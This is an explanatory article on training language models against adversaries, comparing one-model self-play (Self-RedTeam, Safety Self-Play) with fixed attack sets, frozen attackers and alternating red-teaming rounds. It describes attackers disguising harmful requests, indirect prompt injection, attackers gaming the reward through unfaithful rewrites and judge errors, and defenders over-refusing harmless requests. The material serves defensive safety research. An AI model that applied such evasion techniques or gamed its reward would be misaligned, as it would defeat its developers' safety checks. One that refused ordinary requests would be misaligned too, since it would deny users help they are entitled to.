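# Self-play from a shared starting model compared with fixed external adversaries in model training

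## What is self-play from a shared starting model, and what is a fixed external adversary?

Adversarial training trains a model against an adversary, a source of inputs meant to expose the model's failures. In self-play from a shared starting model, the adversary starts as the same model and learns alongside it. A fixed external adversary comes from elsewhere, such as a dataset of human-written attacks or a model from another family, and does not change during training. Both methods aim to produce a language model that behaves well on inputs its developers did not foresee.

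In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each round begins with a seed, a plain request such as one for a program that deletes government files. One player, the attacker, rewrites the seed to make its harmful purpose harder to recognise. The other, the defender, sees only the rewritten request and answers it. A separate model, the judge, then assigns three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. In this example, the attacker wins the round if the defender provides the harmful program, and the defender wins if it declines.

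Half of the seeds are harmless. For example, a request for a program that reads public government files looks much like the harmful one. In these rounds, the attacker tries to make the request look suspicious while keeping it harmless, and wins if the defender refuses. Without these rounds, the defender could win every time by refusing everything, which would make it safe but useless. Refusing harmless requests, called over-refusal, is the most common drawback of safety training.

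Each player follows a policy, written π(y | x), a rule that gives the probability of each possible output y for an input x. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its policy. The judge's labels become a reward, a number that is high when a player did what its role requires and low otherwise. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights to make outputs that earned a high reward more probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of exchanges.

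Defenders are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through, but studies count it differently. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, a platform that matches attackers against defenders, count the share of rounds in which the attacker reached its declared objective. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, which describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained, count the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries ten times against each of a hundred test cases and succeeds exactly once on each, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per test case. In the results of Liu and colleagues, one column headed "attack success rate" instead measures how often the defender answers harmless requests, so a higher figure is better.

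### Two questions inside one contrast

Self-play and a fixed external adversary differ in two ways. The opponent can learn during training or stay fixed, and it can come from the same model or from outside. These choices are independent, though people who compare the two methods usually treat them as one.

| | The opponent stays fixed | The opponent learns |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from the same model | A frozen copy of the starting model writes attacks for the copy in training (a hypothetical case) | Liu and colleagues: one network plays both attacker and defender |
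| It comes from outside | The "Defender-Only" baseline of Liu and colleagues: the defender trains on a stored set of attacks | Controlled runs by Wallace and colleagues: two different OpenAI models attack and defend, and both learn |

In Liu and colleagues' self-play setup, the opponent keeps learning and is the model itself. Neither is true in their Defender-Only baseline, so the two setups differ on both dimensions of the table. If the self-play defender turns out more robust, either difference or both could be the cause. A frozen copy would help separate these explanations, since it has the same origin as the self-play attacker but doesn't learn. Liu and colleagues don't include it among the six training arrangements they compare. Wallace and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of learning, because they train defenders against frozen language models with attack instructions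 and also against an attacker that learns.

An adversary can also be more or less fixed, depending on how out of date it is when the model meets it. A stored dataset never changes. In the older cycle of safety work, a developer trains an attacker against the current model, retrains the model on the attacks the attacker found, and repeats, so the opponent changes only between rounds. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) alternates much faster. It updates the attacker for a set number of steps while the defender stays frozen, then freezes the attacker and updates the defender. Each player trains against a frozen opponent during its turn, but both adapt over the whole run. The term co-training covers both this method and fully simultaneous updates.

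### How closely related the players are

Players can also share an origin to different degrees. Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a single network as both attacker and defender throughout training. A role instruction sets which part the network plays, and an update that improves its attacks changes the same weights that produce its defence. Researchers say such players have shared weights.

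Two copies of one model can also start with the same weights and then be trained separately, which is called shared initialisation. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model. The attacker and defender are separate networks, each with its own reward, so their weights diverge during training. The attacker starts with everything the defender has learned but can then develop differently.

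In the third arrangement, the attacker and defender start from different models. In their controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues start the attacker from an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and the defender from a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Because OpenAI developed both, they probably share much of their training data. An attacker from another company, or a group of human testers, would differ more from the defender.

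Some experiments do not fit clearly into either arrangement. In their runs with Llama 3.1 8B, Paulus and colleagues could not use a plain copy of the model as the attacker because it refuses to write attacks, so they used a variant with its refusal behaviour removed. The two players were closely related but had different starting weights, so it is hard to say whether the attacker counts as the same model or as an outsider.

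The distinction matters in practice because a copy begins with the starting model's weaknesses. If the starting model handles some language badly or does not recognise a particular kind of harm, its copy may have trouble writing attacks that exploit that gap. Such a gap is a blind spot, meaning a class of inputs on which the model fails and which its training has not exposed. A fixed external adversary may be able to target the blind spot from the start, but it may also waste attacks on weaknesses this model does not have.

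Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about copies. They argue that if both players begin in the same state, the model can "surface and correct its own blind spots" instead of learning an external adversary's attacks too narrowly (overfitting). They offer this as a rationale for their design and do not test it by replacing the copy with an external adversary that also learns. Their argument also conflates shared initialisation with shared weights. Starting in the same state requires only shared initialisation, but their method shares the weights for the whole run. Paulus and colleagues accept a common starting point in their Qwen runs but reject shared weights, arguing that one set of weights entangles the two objectives.

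Authors use "self-play" for all of these arrangements. Liu and colleagues apply it to one network in two roles. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, define it as an agent's improvement by playing against or together with a copy of itself, which covers copies that diverge. Wallace and colleagues use it for an attacker that trains against a whole collection of other models. Paulus and colleagues reserve the word for a single model that serves both roles, so they do not call their own method self-play even when both players start from the same base. A reader who sees the term in a title therefore knows that training involved at least two players, but knows little about how they are related.

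Douglas and colleagues also distinguish a related practice, in which a model retrains on its own outputs without an opponent. They show that this can correct certain errors, such as a model's tendency to treat its own earlier guess as evidence that the guess was right. The benefit comes from training on the results of its own actions, and the procedure doesn't search for the model's weak points.

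### From backgammon to language models

Self-play is older than language models. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a neural network, trained at IBM, that learned to play backgammon from the outcomes of games against itself. The network estimates its prospects at each position, and training moves each estimate towards the next one, so the final result gradually influences the estimates for earlier positions. Until then, programs that learned from their own games had tended to play in odd, brittle ways that strong opponents could exploit.

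Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the network began with random weights and reached a strong intermediate level when given only a raw description of the board. After he added hand-designed features of the position, it came close to the best human players. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. However, human players later found ways to defeat other superhuman Go programs.

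*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using the same kind of training for questions that a person cannot judge unaided. Two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example from Go, a novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, is good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then for the reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, where counting the score is easy.

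They also gave a reason to expect such training to work, which later authors have largely adopted. If both agents start out random, each at first needs only to beat a random opponent, and as one improves, the other faces a harder task. The difficulty therefore rises with the player's ability, and nobody has to design a curriculum. An outside opponent isn't matched to the model's ability in this way, so it may be too weak to teach the model anything, or so strong that the model never wins and has no success to learn from.

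The 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues offered thin evidence, with only one machine-learning experiment. Two players revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A search procedure chose the moves and neither player learned anything, so the experiment tested the debate game but not self-play training. Debate was meant to help a human supervise a system more capable than the human, and Irving and colleagues said they had not designed it to make models robust.

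*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applied debate training to language models, and work on attack and defence followed in 2025 and 2026. In these safety games, as in board games, the difficulty rises during self-play. But one player writes requests and the other answers them, whereas both players in Go make the same kind of move. The winner also depends on a judge that makes mistakes, while in Go the rules decide who won.

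### What a comparison has to measure

A fair comparison of training opponents first tests the defender on attacks it did not see in training. Success against the training attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a model can learn to recognise only those attacks. Wallace and colleagues train their defender on the weaker half of a set of attacks and test it on the stronger half. They also hold out one dataset from each area of use and all of agentic coding, where the model uses tools to work on software. Liu and colleagues also test against automated attackers that, unlike a stored test set, adjust to the defender's answers.

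A robustness score measured after training also means little without the same score for the model before training. Shen and colleagues report a thirty-round run in which a deliberately minimal defence achieved a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the underlying model refused all thirty attacks on its own.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure how many kinds of failure an opponent finds. An attacker can score very highly by repeating one reliable trick that exposes a single weakness. This narrowing is called mode collapse, and it is hard to measure because two attacks can use the same tactic in entirely different words. Liu and colleagues measure overlap in wording and similarity in meaning, and they also use a language model to sort attacks into a published list of 35 tactics. Sorting by tactic comes closest to counting kinds of failure, but it can't count a tactic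 missing from the list as a separate kind.

Attack success rate doesn't measure how useful the defender remains, so a bad result can look excellent on that metric alone. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. Applied to Llama 3.1 8B, it nearly eliminated harmful answers. But on a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, it also cut the share that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

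Using one network for both roles saves the memory that a second model would need, but the attacks still have to be generated during training. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44 to 48% longer than training on stored attacks, roughly in line with the 50% more training examples it generated. The self-play defender therefore trained on more examples as well as against a different opponent. Unless a study gives the fixed-adversary model the same amount of extra training, any advantage for self-play may come partly from the additional examples.

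## How does training against a fixed adversary work?

Researchers worked out the mathematics of adversarial training on image classifiers before they applied it to language models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, in which training minimises a quantity that an attacker tries to maximise:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

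Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. The loss L is high when the network classifies the image wrongly. The attacker can change the image by any δ in S, a set of permitted changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. It picks the δ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to make the average of this worst-case loss over the data, written E, as small as possible.

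A solution with a loss close to zero guarantees that almost no permitted change can fool the network, because the loss is measured on the worst change and no other change does more damage.

Finding the exact worst change is usually impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This procedure starts at a random point near the image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into S if it has left, and repeats. The network trains on the altered image, and the next attack targets the updated network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% of images altered by the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

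The attack procedure never changes in this method, but the attacks follow the model. A stored set of attacks removes that inner maximum. The developer collects attacks a₁ to aₙ once, and training minimises the average loss over them:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(θ, aᵢ, yᵢ)

The stored attacks may have been the worst ones for the model on which the developer collected them, but they stay fixed while training changes the model's weights. If the stored attacks are all permitted, an attacker who can choose any permitted attack can do at least as much damage as they do, so a low loss on the stored set puts no upper limit on the worst-case loss. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

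With language, it is hard to specify which texts an attacker may write, and words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Developers therefore approximate the attacker with a dataset, a frozen model, or repeated rounds of data collection.

### Reinforcement learning on stored attacks

A developer gathers attacks from human testers, automated searches or records of real use, then trains the model on them in the usual cycle of answering, scoring and updating. The attacks stay the same however well the model does.

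*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini developers built such a set. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves, such as an email. The developers began with simulated conversations that involved a range of tools and private information. They then used automated search to produce many thousands of hidden instructions that misled the model, and inserted these into the conversations.

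The developers also needed a good answer to each attack. They gave the model an explicit warning about hidden instructions and kept only the answers that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce these answers. They combined this with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers.

### Training against a frozen attacking model

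A frozen attacking model can write a new attack for every exchange. Only the defender's weights change during training. The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to attack. Its wording varies, but the defender faces the same mixture of attack types throughout training.

An attacker with frozen weights can still adapt its mixture of attacks to the defender if it can test them before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen model a tool for querying the defender, which let it read the defender's response and revise its attack within a single exchange. With the same number of queries, this attacker succeeded in more test cases than one that made independent attempts.

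A developer can also train the attacker before freezing it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen chatbot. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker started from the same model. Before this training, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions using only a short prompt, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that drew those replies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it more for questions whose replies the classifier rated more offensive.

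Perez and colleagues penalized the attacker for straying from its earlier way of writing, to keep it from repeating one successful question. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, though 78% of its questions contained the same word. They used the attacker to find failures and suggested repairs such as removing examples from the chatbot's training data. To turn this into adversarial training, a developer would freeze the attacker and train the chatbot on the attacker's questions.

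Newer attackers are trained in much the same way. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) starts from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, and uses three targets, including Qwen3-8B itself. A correctly formatted attack earns a small reward even if it fails, and a large one if it succeeds.

### Alternating rounds

Stored attacks lose their value once the model has learned to refuse them, which is why the older cycle of safety work goes back to collecting after each retraining. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, automated this cycle:

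1. An attacker based on Qwen2.5-1.5B learns by reinforcement learning against a frozen defender. A classifier estimates how likely each answer is to be harmful, and requests that score above a threshold go into a collection.
2. The defender receives each collected request together with an instruction to refuse it, and then trains on the refusals it has written.
3. The attacker goes back to its original weights, and collection starts again against the retrained defender.

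Attacks that used to work no longer earn a reward, so each new attacker has to find different ones. Resetting the attacker also distinguishes this method from co-training, in which the attacker keeps what it has learned. The variety of attacks stopped growing after about five rounds. Yun and colleagues then trained a last attacker to imitate the attacks from all rounds and used 1,024 of its requests to train the final defender. The final defender therefore still trains on a stored set of attacks, though a much broader one. Training the attackers took 22 hours 34 minutes, and retraining the defender added only 1 hour 18 minutes.

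The classifier's labels determine what counts as an attack, and some of them are wrong. One of the published examples is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, and a defender trained to refuse every collected request would learn to refuse questions like that. Yun and colleagues gave one retrained defender six tests of general ability and found little change, but none of those tests measures over-refusal.

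### Why near-perfect scores can mislead

Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between a model's answers. Once the defender blocks every stored attack, its answers all earn much the same reward, which leaves almost no signal for further training. The reward also doesn't depend on how the defender blocks an attack, so a defender that recognises harmful purposes can get the same score as one that recognises phrases common in the dataset.

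Suppose there are ten classes of attack, and the training data contain four of them. Before training, attacks from every class succeed 60% of the time. After training, attacks from the four classes in the data succeed only 1% of the time, even in new wordings. Two other classes resemble those four, and their success rate falls to 30%. The remaining four classes stay at 60%. If the loss is simply the share of attacks that succeed, the measurements come out as follows:

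| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training attacks | 60% | 1% |
| New attacks from the same four classes | 60% | 1% |
| Outside test, all ten classes in equal numbers | 60% | 30.4% |
| Attacker that uses only the defender's weakest class | 60% | 60% |

The outside figure is 30.4%, the average across ten classes of attack: four at 1%, two at 30% and four at 60%. Testing on a held-out part of the dataset would not reveal the problem, because those attacks come from the same four classes the developer trained on, which are the ones at 1%. Collecting more attacks from these classes wouldn't help much. But if the developer added one of the classes at 60% and its rate also fell to 1%, the outside figure would drop to 24.5%. Gemini's developers guarded against one version of this problem by using different tools in the training and test sets.

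Yun and colleagues measured a similar gap. They trained defenders on attacks from three other reinforcement-learning methods, each of which trained its attacker against a fixed target. Averaged over four defender models, these defenders blocked 98 to 100% of attacks from the method they had trained on, but only 45 to 72% of those from the alternating rounds. The training partly carried over, since untrained defenders blocked just 11% of those from the alternating rounds. All the attackers shared a base model and a classifier, so the gap might well be larger for an unrelated attacker.

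The Defender-Only baseline of Liu and colleagues shows the same pattern. Its defender quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness in training. In outside tests, the Qwen2.5-14B version gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the plainly harmful requests in one benchmark, but to 51.4% of the disguised requests in another, WildJailbreak, down from 74.2% before training.

Training against attacks computed from the network's current weights can still fail if the attacks are too similar. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against a simpler attack of this kind, which takes a single step from the original image. When the permitted changes were large, this attack produced "a very restricted set of adversarial examples", and the networks overfitted to them and showed no robustness against the multi-step attack. With smaller permitted changes, the two attacks gave similar results, and the single-step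 attack, which needs less computation, was reasonable to train against.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, explain such failures through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They apply it mainly to attackers that train against a fixed defender. The same reasoning applies to a defender that trains on fixed attacks, because its score on them is only a stand-in for robustness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that adaptive attackers can defeat many defences that look strong on fixed tests.

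### What fixed adversaries do well

A stored set of attacks makes results reproducible. Two developers can train on it and compare their defenders directly. With a learning opponent, a fall in attack success could mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has got worse, and developers need further tests to tell which.

Training is also more stable when the attacks are fixed, because the task doesn't change while the model is learning it. A strong attacker that adapts to the model can prevent a weak model from learning at all. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the multi-step attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images accurately. A developer who uses a stored set of attacks can choose their difficulty in advance.

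Once someone has generated a set of attacks, other developers can reuse it with little extra work. Yun and colleagues took 1,024 requests collected against Qwen2.5-1.5B and used them to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These models blocked 97 to 99% of the test attacks. But the test attacks also came from attackers trained against the small model, so the result doesn't show how well the larger models would block attacks from attackers trained against them.

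Perhaps the best reason to use outside attacks is that they can contain knowledge the model lacks. Perez and colleagues compared questions written by their attacking models with questions written by paid human adversaries. They found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the questions from attackers trained by reinforcement learning. They concluded that human and automated testing find different failures and complement each other. They also warned that an attacking model inherits biases from its training data, which make it neglect some topics. Attacks from production are useful because they show what people actually try against a deployed system. Ma and colleagues note that human testing is expensive and can psychologically harm the people who do it.

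OpenAI's recent practice combines several of these methods. Wallace and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on attacks from human testers, prompted models and production as a common approach, but they object that these datasets are small enough for models to overfit. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-Red had learned through self-play, but GPT-5.6 trained on a set of attacks that GPT-Red had generated, and Wallace and colleagues don't describe GPT-Red as learning from GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.2, so the process resembles alternating rounds, with a stronger attacker for each release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a collection of human-written attacks from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge, which it had kept out of the model's training.

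## How can one model play both attacker and defender?

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, the network being trained generates new attacks at every step, so the method doesn't depend on a stored set. The network's instruction determines whether it attacks or defends. Given a seed request s and the attacker's instruction I_A, the network with weights θ samples an attack a from π_θ(a | s, I_A). Given that attack and the defender's instruction I_D, the same network samples an answer y from π_θ(y | a, I_D).

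### One training step

Each step of Self-RedTeam runs as follows:

1. The training program takes a frozen snapshot of the network and draws a batch of harmful and harmless seed requests.
2. Half of the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender. For the rest, the network acts as attacker. It writes out some private reasoning and then a new version of the request.
3. The network acts as defender. It receives the request without the attacker's reasoning, writes private reasoning of its own, and answers.
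4. The judge, an openly available classifier called WildGuard-7B, receives the request and the answer but neither player's reasoning. It labels harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.
5. The program turns the labels into a reward for each player and updates the network on a mixture of attack and defence examples.

The next step starts from the updated network, so both players have changed. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, which took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

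The update works on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. For each token, the program computes ρ, the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the snapshot. It then changes the weights to increase the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

A is the advantage, which is positive if the output's reward was higher than usual for its role and negative if it was lower. Training makes the token more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move a probability much further in a single step. Before computing A, the program subtracts a small penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, much as Perez and colleagues did with their attacker.

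Liu and colleagues hide the reasoning so that each player can plan without revealing its plan. In one published exchange, the seed concerns exploiting vulnerable people for gain. In their hidden reasoning, the attacker plans to give this general aim a specific setting, and the defender identifies several signs of fraud.

They also trained models without any reasoning. The Llama 3.1 8B defender then answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 85.2% when it reasoned first. Reasoning made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 95.2% without it and 94.0% with it. These runs removed the reasoning instead of letting the opponent read it, so they don't show whether hiding it matters.

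### What the reward encourages

The rewards have four parts:

Defender's reward = R_harm + R_refusal + R_format

Attacker's reward = −R_harm − R_refusal + R_format + R_intent

R_harm is +r_harm if the answer is harmless and −r_harm if it is harmful. R_refusal is +r_refusal if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and −r_refusal if it does the opposite. R_format rewards each player for correctly separating its reasoning from its answer. R_intent rewards the attacker if its rewritten request is of the same kind as the seed, harmful or harmless, and penalises it otherwise.

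The first two parts make up the game reward. Whatever the defender gains from them, the attacker loses, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The other two parts are not, and the safety theorem of Liu and colleagues covers only the zero-sum part. With r_harm and r_refusal both set to 1, the defender's game reward comes out as follows:

| Request | Defender's answer | R_harm | R_refusal | Game reward |
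|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Answers harmfully | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Answers safely without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Answers | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

When half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages a reward of +1, one that answers everything averages 0, and one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones averages +2. Refusing everything is therefore a safe fallback, but it earns only half the possible reward.

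The reward values also determine how cautious the defender should be when it can't tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose a request is harmful with probability p. Refusing earns 2p on average, while answering in full earns 2(1 − p) − 2p, or 2 − 4p, so refusing earns more when p is above one third. If r_harm were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to one quarter. A developer can therefore make the defender more cautious by raising r_harm relative to r_refusal.

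The defender sometimes has a third choice, which is to give an answer that helps with the harmless reading of the request and contains nothing dangerous. This earns 2(1 − p), which is more than refusal earns when p is below one half. But if the request is clearly harmful, a safe and informative reply earns 0 and a flat refusal earns +2. The reward therefore discourages the defender from explaining a danger or suggesting a legal alternative, unless the judge also counts the reply as a refusal.

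These figures depend on the judge's labels, which can be wrong. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels both the request and the harmful answer as harmless. The defender then earns +2 for answering. The attacker loses 2, plus the R_intent penalty for seeming to have changed a harmful seed into a harmless one. Training thus discourages the attacker from writing attacks that the judge can't recognise and rewards the defender for answering them, so the model can fail to recognise the same attacks as the judge.

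### Why the attacker must keep the seed's intent

The harmless seeds discourage the defender from refusing everything, but only if the requests that reach it are still harmless. The attacker can get a higher reward by changing them. With a harmless request, its reward from the game is usually at most 0, which it gets when the defender refuses. If it turns the harmless seed into a harmful request and the defender complies, it gets +2.

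Late in training, the attacker's incentive reverses because the defender reliably refuses harmful requests. Each refused harmful request lowers the attacker's reward by 2, while a harmless request that looks suspicious enough to be refused doesn't lower it at all. Without R_intent, the attacker would get a higher reward if it stopped writing harmful requests, and the defender would get no more practice against them.

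Let r be the size of R_intent. When the seed is harmful and the defender refuses, the attacker gets r − 2 if it kept the request harmful and −r if it switched to a harmless one, so keeping the intent gives a higher reward only if r is greater than 1. The same threshold applies to harmless seeds, where the attacker gets r for a faithful rewrite that draws a refusal and 2 − r for an unfaithful one that draws a harmful answer.

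Liu and colleagues observed such drift when they trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. The share of its rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 50%. Half the seeds were harmful, so an attacker that turned every seed into the same kind of request would also score about 50%. They conclude that their attacker was exploiting unfaithful rewrites to raise its success rate.

### Why each role needs its own average

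When one network is trained to win as both attacker and defender, each gain for one role is a loss for the other, and the updates can cancel. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes this in a symmetric game where a program scores the same output once for each side. If the output earns r as one player, it earns −r as the other. The rewards average zero, so the two advantages are equal and opposite. Both multiply the same gradient, the direction in which the weights would change to make that output more probable, so the update is always zero.

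The two players in Self-RedTeam write different texts, so their updates don't automatically cancel. The attacker's reward changes the probability of the attack under the attacker's instruction, and the defender's reward changes the probability of the answer under the defender's instruction. The updates can still interfere because they alter the same weights, which is why Paulus and colleagues prefer separate networks.

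A subtler problem arises when the program compares both roles with one shared average. Take four rounds in which the defender does the right thing three times and once refuses a harmless request. Its game rewards are +2, +2, +2 and 0, and the attacker's are −2, −2, −2 and 0. To normalise these rewards, the program subtracts an average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread:

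| Output | Reward | Advantage, both roles together | Advantage, each role separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, correct rounds | +2 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Defender, mistaken refusal | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Attacker, failed attacks | −2 | −1.15 | −0.58 |
| Attacker, successful attack | 0 | 0 | +1.73 |

With a shared average, the one round in which the defender made a mistake has no effect on either player. The program reinforces everything else the defender did and discourages everything else the attacker did. With separate averages, that round gives the largest advantages of the four, so the attack that worked becomes more probable and the mistaken refusal less probable. Liu and colleagues normalise each role separately and found this "particularly important for achieving good performance", though they give no figures for runs without it.

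Researchers who train models on ordinary games have reached the same solution. *SPIRAL* (2025), which uses one network for both sides of zero-sum games, keeps a separate average for each role because one role can have an advantage, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. *SPIRAL* says that separate averages reduce random variation in the updates. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains models on social games, makes the stronger claim that a shared average biases the updates. *SPIRAL*'s description is safer, because in the standard theory, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise in individual updates. But with small batches, that noise can be large enough to matter.

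### What the added fine-tuning preserves

The game reward doesn't measure whether an answer is well written or complete. Liu and colleagues found that models trained only on this reward became worse at ordinary conversation. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, the average answer shrank to about a quarter of its earlier length.

Their remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning on examples that the starting model wrote. Before self-play begins, that model answers 30,000 prompts, half from the same source as the harmless seeds and half from a general chat dataset. In a new session, it receives each prompt with its own answer and writes reasoning that could have led to that answer. Classifiers then remove examples that contain harmful content or mistaken refusals, fewer than 3% of the total. During self-play, every update also makes the remaining examples more probable.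 The model learns little that is new from them because they come from its starting version, but they keep it close to its earlier way of answering.

Liu and colleagues measured conversation with AlpacaEval 2, in which another model compares each answer with one from GPT-4o. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won, after a correction for the length of its answers:

| Starting model | Before training | Self-play without reasoning | Self-play with private reasoning | With reasoning and fine-tuning |
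|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.1 | 19.1 | 14.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal removed | 19.2 | 13.7 | 10.5 | 16.3 |

Fine-tuning recovered all of the loss on the two Qwen models and part of it on the Llama models. Liu and colleagues blame the loss on a reward that doesn't encourage natural dialogue. But of the four models trained on the same game reward without private reasoning, three lost less than two points. The new reasoning format therefore probably accounts for much of the loss, and the stored examples help because they show the model how to use that format for ordinary requests.

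Other abilities responded differently. The share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B followed every formatting instruction fell from 74.3% to 65.8% with self-play, and fine-tuning raised it only to 68.4%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than a point throughout. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the safety training. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from 31.8% to 48.9%, but lowered the rate for the Llama model without refusals.

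### Safety Self-Play and its replay of failures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one network for both roles, in a method they call Safety Self-Play. It starts from 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless ones. The network writes an attack for a goal and then answers it, and a judging model scores the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the defender refused or safely redirected the request, so this judge doesn't penalise a safe reply for failing to refuse. A score of 5 means that it did what the attacker wanted. The rewards are

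r_att = (score − 1) / 4 and r_def = (5 − score) / 4

For example, a score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The five-point scale gives the attacker some reward for partial success, whereas Self-RedTeam's judge labels an answer either harmful or harmless.

Wang and colleagues train both roles with a single objective, the average of λ r_att + r_def, where λ sets the weight of the attacker's reward. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the sum equals λ + (1 − λ) r_def. If λ is 1, the sum is always 1 and training can't improve it. If λ is below 1, a network could maximise the sum by writing useless attacks and refusing them. The roles compete only if r_att updates the network's attacks and r_def updates its answers, as in Self-RedTeam. Wang and colleagues don't include λ in their list of key settings, so a reader can't tell what value they used.

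The main addition in Safety Self-Play is a memory of past failures. In plain self-play, the model may train on an attack only once and then forget how to handle it. Safety Self-Play stores the attacker's goal in an attack pool if the attacker earns a reward below 0.5, and stores the attack in a defence pool if the defender does. The program later has the current network retry items from both pools, records the new rewards, and removes an item once its reward reaches 0.5.

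The defence pool is in effect a small stored set of attacks inside the self-play loop, without the main weakness of such sets, because the program discards attacks that the model has learned to handle. Both pools levelled off at about 80 items after about 75 steps, and most of the early failures had gone by the end of training. But the threshold for storing an attack is lenient. An answer that scores 3 earns the defender exactly 0.5, so the program doesn't store the attack, even though Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 as a successful attack in their tests.

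To choose which failures to replay, the program gives each item i a priority:

(1 − r_i) + c √( ln N / (n_i + 1) )

Here r_i is the item's latest reward, n_i is the number of times the program has replayed it, N is the number of items in the pool, and c is √2. The first term favours items on which the network does badly, and the second favours items the program has rarely replayed. This rule, called an upper confidence bound, is common when a program must divide its effort between known and uncertain options.

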